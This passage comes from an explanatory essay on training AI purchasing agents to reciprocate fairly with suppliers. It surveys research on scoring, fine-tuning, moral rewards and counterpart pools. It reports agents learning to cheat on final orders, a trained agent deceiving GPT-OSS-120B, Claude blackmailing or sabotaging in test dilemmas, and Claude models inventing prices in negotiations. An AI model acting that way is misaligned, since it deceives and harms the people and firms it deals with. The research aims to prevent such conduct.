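The alternative is to add up the payoffs from a series of orders. With ten orders and a supplier that plays tit-for-tat, always paying earns 30 and always reversing earns 14. Reversing one early payment and then going back to paying earns 29, one point less than always paying. But reversing only the tenth payment earns 32, so the agent learns to cheat on the last order. The developer can avoid this by giving each series a 10 per cent chance of ending after every order. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between fixed and random lengths in its own training,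 so random endings may matter less in practice than in this example.

Some training methods already use one score for several sessions. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes one that gives early attempts credit for information that helps in later ones. However, *Connect the Dots* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind has the model attempt the same task repeatedly, and that agents with persistent memory still lack dedicated training. The purchasing agent's simulated supplier also has to remember past orders. Otherwise the agent can cheat it every time, however many orders the score covers.

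### Why the right lesson takes longer

Scoring the agent on a series of ten orders also adds noise. Suppose chance events, such as changes in freight costs, give the profit on each order a standard deviation of 2 points. On a single order, reversing the payment gains 2 points against noise of 2. Over ten orders, one reversal loses 1 point against noise of 2 × √10, or about 6.3. The number of samples needed to detect an effect grows with the square of noise divided by effect, so detecting the loss takes about 40 times as many series as detecting the gain takes single orders. Each series contains ten orders, so an agent scored on whole series needs about 400 times as many orders to learn not to cheat as an agent scored on single orders needs to learn to cheat.

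*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that one total also doesn't show which of the ten decisions caused it. The survey describes agents that settled into repetitive, safe behaviour when they got only one score at the end. A purchasing agent might similarly learn never to pay any supplier before counting.

Researchers disagree about how fast the noise grows. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares it to a random walk, as in the calculation above. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that how much final results vary after the same action can grow exponentially. *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that no rule based on length alone holds in every case.

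Piche and colleagues reduced the noise by playing several games with the same random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. In their most complex game, learning stalled without this step.

Scoring agents over a longer period does not guarantee cooperation, though. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B against each other and scored each on whole games of 20 rounds. Both still learned to defect, and earned 1 point a round. In another experiment, they updated one copy's weights after every game. They updated the other's only after five games and scored it on all five. The copy scored over five games learned to lead its partner into a pattern it could exploit. Its prompt contained the last round and a count of earlier outcomes, much like a short conduct record.

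### Written instructions

Instructions need no training, and a firm can change them quickly. Piche and colleagues tested this approach by telling an untrained Qwen 2.5 7B model to reciprocate. It played much like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in two more complex games.

In one of these, Split No-Comm, two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls, which they value differently. In the other, Trust-and-Split, they can exchange messages before dividing coins, and each player does so without knowing how much the other values them. In both games, the players do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more.

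This is a small, old model, and current ones follow instructions better. But in the TASMAN negotiations, written guidance on using trust scores helped Grok much more than Gemini, so a firm can't assume that a sensible instruction will change what its agent does.

### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which the model learns to reproduce. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) shows how to make such examples without human judges. It defines two kinds of player, one purely self-interested and one morally motivated, calculates the best decision for each in a prisoner's dilemma where one side moves first, and fine-tunes GPT-4o on those decisions. The method is transparent, but the designer has to assume how likely the other side is to cooperate, which the purchasing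 agent has to find out.

Liu and colleagues instead chose training examples by the reasoning they contained. They wanted to know whether thinking about the future protects a model against the memory curse, the fall in cooperation as models see more past rounds. They collected written reasoning from six models in the three-player Public Goods Game and discarded the roughly 28 per cent that lacked words such as "future" and "long-term". From the rest, they drew 12,000 examples balanced across models and history lengths.

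Llama-3.3-70B then rated each example from 0 to 10 on three qualities. Liu and colleagues kept the 5,124 examples that scored at least 9 for attention to the future, 9 for coherence and 7 for specific use of the history. Removing those with too much backward-looking language left 4,285, and limiting the number with similar openings left 1,843. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these and kept the other 92 for checking. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

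The trained model then played against copies of itself, as the original had. The table shows how often each model cooperated, in per cent, when it could see 2 or 80 past rounds.

| Game | Original, 2 rounds | Trained, 2 rounds | Original, 80 rounds | Trained, 80 rounds | Gain at 80, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100.0 | 85.3 | 100.0 | 14.7 |
| Public Goods Game | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
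| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 | 79.3 |
| Trust Game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Three of the four games were new to the trained model, and two of them used different labels for cooperation, so the model had learned more than to repeat a label. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed. But the Traveler's Dilemma result was unstable. With 5, 20 or 40 rounds in view, between 12 and 25 per cent of runs collapsed into mutual undercutting.

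### Judgement or indiscriminate cooperation

A model that always cooperated would produce almost the same table. Ninety-eight per cent of Liu and colleagues' examples ended in cooperation, although the team did not select examples by their final move. The partner was always another copy of the model, so cooperating was always a good choice. The collapsed runs suggest that the trained model can still respond to defection by defecting in at least one game, but they don't show that it does so at the right time.

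A test against persistent defectors would settle this. If a supplier ships short on all ten orders, a buyer that always pays earns 0 and the supplier earns 50. A buyer that plays tit-for-tat earns 9, and the supplier earns 14. *SODE* (2026) offers a measure for this, the cooperation rate with generous partners minus the rate with extortionate ones. An agent that cooperates indiscriminately scores zero. The students described earlier, who played against both kinds of program, scored 34 percentage points.

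The examples could also be better balanced. Some should apply the same reasoning about the future to a bad supplier: "If I keep prepaying, the next three orders will be short too, so I will pay after the count." Liu and colleagues present their training as a way to test a hypothesis and do not recommend it as a remedy. The training provides fairly strong evidence that reasoning style affects cooperation, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison model trained on equally cooperative examples that did not mention the future.

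### Reinforcement learning against varied counterparts

Training with varied partners can produce cooperation without any reward for it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026) trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half of its games against another learning network and half against fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Its only information about its partner was the moves. The networks learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods.

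The networks came to cooperate through extortion. Training against the random strategies taught a network to work out what its partner was doing and adjust during the game. A network that adjusts can be exploited, and when Weis and colleagues froze one such network's weights, a new network learned to extort it. When two extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

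The networks ended in mutual defection if they trained only against each other. The same happened if they were told at the start of each game which strategy or kind of partner they faced, because they no longer had to work it out. This is a reason to include deliveries and explanations in the purchasing agent's training records, but never a label such as "exploitative supplier".

Weis and colleagues' networks were far simpler than language models, but language models also do badly when they train only against themselves. Piche and colleagues tried this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started out more cooperative than pure defectors but drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their valuations, then each demanded all the coins.

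### Rewards for moral conduct

Tennant and colleagues also tried adding moral rules to the reward. One version takes away 3 points for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Another bases the reward on the two players' combined points. The table shows each reward when the partner cooperated in the previous round.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the model defects | Only the partner defects | Both defect |
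|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty only | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Joint points | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Own points and penalty | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

They trained Gemma 2 2B with each reward for 1,000 episodes, in five runs. The model learned not to defect against a cooperator when trained with the penalty, either alone or combined with its own points. When trained with joint points, it cooperated almost all the time, whatever its partner had done.

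Tennant and colleagues suggest that this last model may have been unable to take the previous move into account. A simpler explanation is that cooperating raises the joint total in the table by 2 whatever the partner does. The monthly order has the same problem. Paying a supplier that ships short gives the two firms 5 points together, and reversing the payment gives them 2, so a purchasing agent with this reward would keep paying the supplier.

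The penalty is a better basis for reciprocity, but it doesn't specify how to treat a defector. The penalty-trained model mostly cooperated during training, but in later tests with new labels for the moves and a random partner, it mostly defected after the partner defected. A developer who wants proportionate retaliation and a return to cooperation has to reward them explicitly. The penalty also has to grow with the size of the order. With the monthly payoffs, it must exceed 2 points to outweigh the gain from cheating an honest supplier, and for an order ten times as large it must exceed 20.

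The rule carried over well to four other games, but all of them used similar payoff tables. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two labels used in training, the model's behaviour changed because it had partly learned to respond to the labels themselves.

Training on the game closest to the task may not be the best choice. *Pedagogical Games* found that training with moral rewards in purely numerical games cut harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated settings. Repeated public goods games had this effect, but two-player reciprocity games, which are more like the monthly order, did not. Liu and colleagues also trained on a public goods game and saw the effect transfer, but neither study tested purchasing.

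### Accounting for how the other side learns

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the counterpart as part of the environment. But a supplier also adapts, so the buyer's conduct today affects what the supplier learns to do later. LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), a 2018 method, has each agent account for its opponent's next learning step when updating itself. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), LOLA's inventors were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, because ordinary learners had kept defecting. The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models.

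Advantage Alignment is a cheaper method that Piche and colleagues adapted for language models. An advantage is how much better an outcome is than the average in the same situation. Ordinary training encourages a decision at time t according to the agent's own advantage, A(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A(t) + βγ × B(t) × [γA(t − 1) + γ²A(t − 2) + …]

Here B(t) is the counterpart's advantage, γ is the time discount, and β is the weight of the extra term. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and paying loses the buyer 1 point now and gives the supplier 2. If the last order went well and the buyer's advantage was 1, the sum is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.62, and training encourages paying. If the supplier cheated on the last order and the buyer's advantage was −3, the sum is −5.86, and training strongly discourages paying. Ordinary training would use −1 in both cases. The formula therefore rewards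 helping a counterpart after good treatment and withholding help after bad treatment.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way, in eight separate runs for each game. The model learned to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperator" learned from the two players' joint points, and the "defector" from only its own points.

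| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from perfect cooperation and in return lost very little to defectors. They also took more than their share from cooperators, so a developer who wants fair dealing needs to add a reward for it.

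Piche and colleagues then froze each trained agent and trained a new one solely to exploit it. The new agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned a higher reward. When the frozen agent was instead GPT-OSS-120B, set to think only briefly, the new agent learned to exploit it within about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim.

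Advantage Alignment is still unreliable. The agents became greedy in two of the eight runs. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The training also needs the counterpart's payoffs, which are available in a simulation but which a real supplier won't disclose. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses this with an agent that learns only from its own reward.

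An agent that cooperates well may also lead others to behave better. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a prisoner's dilemma between teams, one trained agent could spread cooperation to untrained ones just by talking to them. A persuasive cheat might influence other agents the same way, which is another reason to include dishonest counterparts in training.

### Explaining the reasons for a norm

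All of these methods train the agent on what to do, or on reasoning about its own moves. Developers can also teach a model why a norm makes sense. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on invented dilemmas that tempted Claude to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting similar temptations reduced the misconduct rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

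Another set of examples, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks Claude for advice, worked just as well with far less data. The most important step in making them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

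A developer could use the same approach for repeated dealings. One example might have a shop owner ask whether to drop a supplier after one short delivery, and the answer would discuss honest mistakes, deterrence and how the supplier could regain trust. Nobody seems to have tested this. Anthropic has used such methods in its safety training, but Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 still invented prices to get discounts from simulated suppliers, so good reasoning about blackmail evidently doesn't guarantee honest bargaining.

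Kutasov and colleagues also warn against training on the test. Doing so lowered the misconduct rate on that test without improving behaviour on others. The developer should therefore keep the five matched histories out of the training data.

### A pool of counterparts

The counterparts below are a proposed pool for training the purchasing agent. Each one prevents a fault that the agent could develop if it never met that kind of counterpart.

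| Counterpart | How it behaves | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Delivers in full and keeps its promises | Suspecting or refusing everyone |
| Error-prone | Ships short on 10 per cent of orders by accident, often reports it first, and always makes it good | Punishing accidents as if they were theft |
| Exploitative | Ships short every second month, or extorts, or behaves perfectly until a very large order | Paying whatever happens |
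| Reformed | Cheats on several orders, repays what it owes, then delivers in full | Never forgiving |
| Impersonating | Writes under a known supplier's name from a new address, sometimes with correct details of past orders | Giving a stranger the supplier's good record, or blaming the supplier for the stranger's conduct |

In training, some suppliers should reform and then relapse, or the agent will learn that a few good deliveries always mean lasting change. Each kind of counterpart should appear with many different prices, products and writing styles, so that the agent can't recognise a cheat by its wording. The agent should read its records through the same memory system it will use once deployed, with an occasional entry missing or outdated.

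The mix matters as well. Earlier, when 10 per cent of suppliers were dishonest, a supplier with one short delivery was 56 per cent likely to be honest. If half the training pool is dishonest, that figure drops to 12.5 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

An agent trained on such a pool would be far too suspicious of real suppliers. But if dishonest suppliers are as rare in training as in reality, the agent may meet too few to learn from. The developer can include equal numbers of honest and dishonest suppliers and correct for this in the scoring. If 10% of real suppliers are dishonest, the developer would multiply results with dishonest suppliers by 0.2 (0.1/0.5) and results with honest ones by 1.8 (0.9/0.5).

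Fixed scripts will not cover every way to cheat. Piche and colleagues also trained their agents against earlier versions of themselves, and agents trained without those earlier versions returned to greedy play in Split No-Comm. After each round of training, the developer could freeze the purchasing agent, train a new supplier to profit from it, and add that supplier to the pool if it earns more by cheating than by trading honestly.

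More variety can also make agents perform worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) taught agents through a sequence of increasingly complex games, which lowered their payoffs in the final game by 27.4 per cent. The developer should compare the finished agent with the untrained one to check whether the pool helped.

### A fixed norm or the principal's instructions

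A developer can train a model to follow one policy on when to retaliate and when to forgive, or let each firm set its own. A trained policy applies even when the firm has written no instructions, and a supplier can't remove it by planting text in the agent's memory. It also protects counterparts from a firm that wants to cheat them. If suppliers know the policy, it can deter short deliveries starting with the first order.

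But a norm that suits one trade may be wrong for another, because a short delivery is stronger evidence of dishonesty where honest suppliers rarely fail. The owner may know how often honest suppliers fail and what the relationship is worth, but the developer does not. Cheats could also exploit a single norm in a widely used model. If every copy excused one shortfall a year, a dishonest supplier could underdeliver to every customer once a year.

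It is better to train agents in what should hold in every trade: honesty, keeping agreements with counterparts that keep theirs, and recording who did what. The firm's instructions should set how many failures to excuse, what loss to accept and when to restore prepayment.

The developer then has to train the agent to follow those instructions, and can do so by varying them within the pool. In one series, the firm might excuse one shortfall and require two full deliveries before it prepays again. In the next, with the same supplier and the same deliveries, it might excuse two shortfalls and require four full deliveries. The reward would depend on whether the agent applied the policy it was given. Some series should also include an instruction to cheat, such as claiming that 300 boxes are missing when 100 are. In those series, the developer should reward the agent for refusing that instruction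 and continuing with the rest of the order.

Most small firms can control only the instructions. They place far too few orders to train a model on, so they depend on the developer to train the behaviour and can only test whether the model has learned it.
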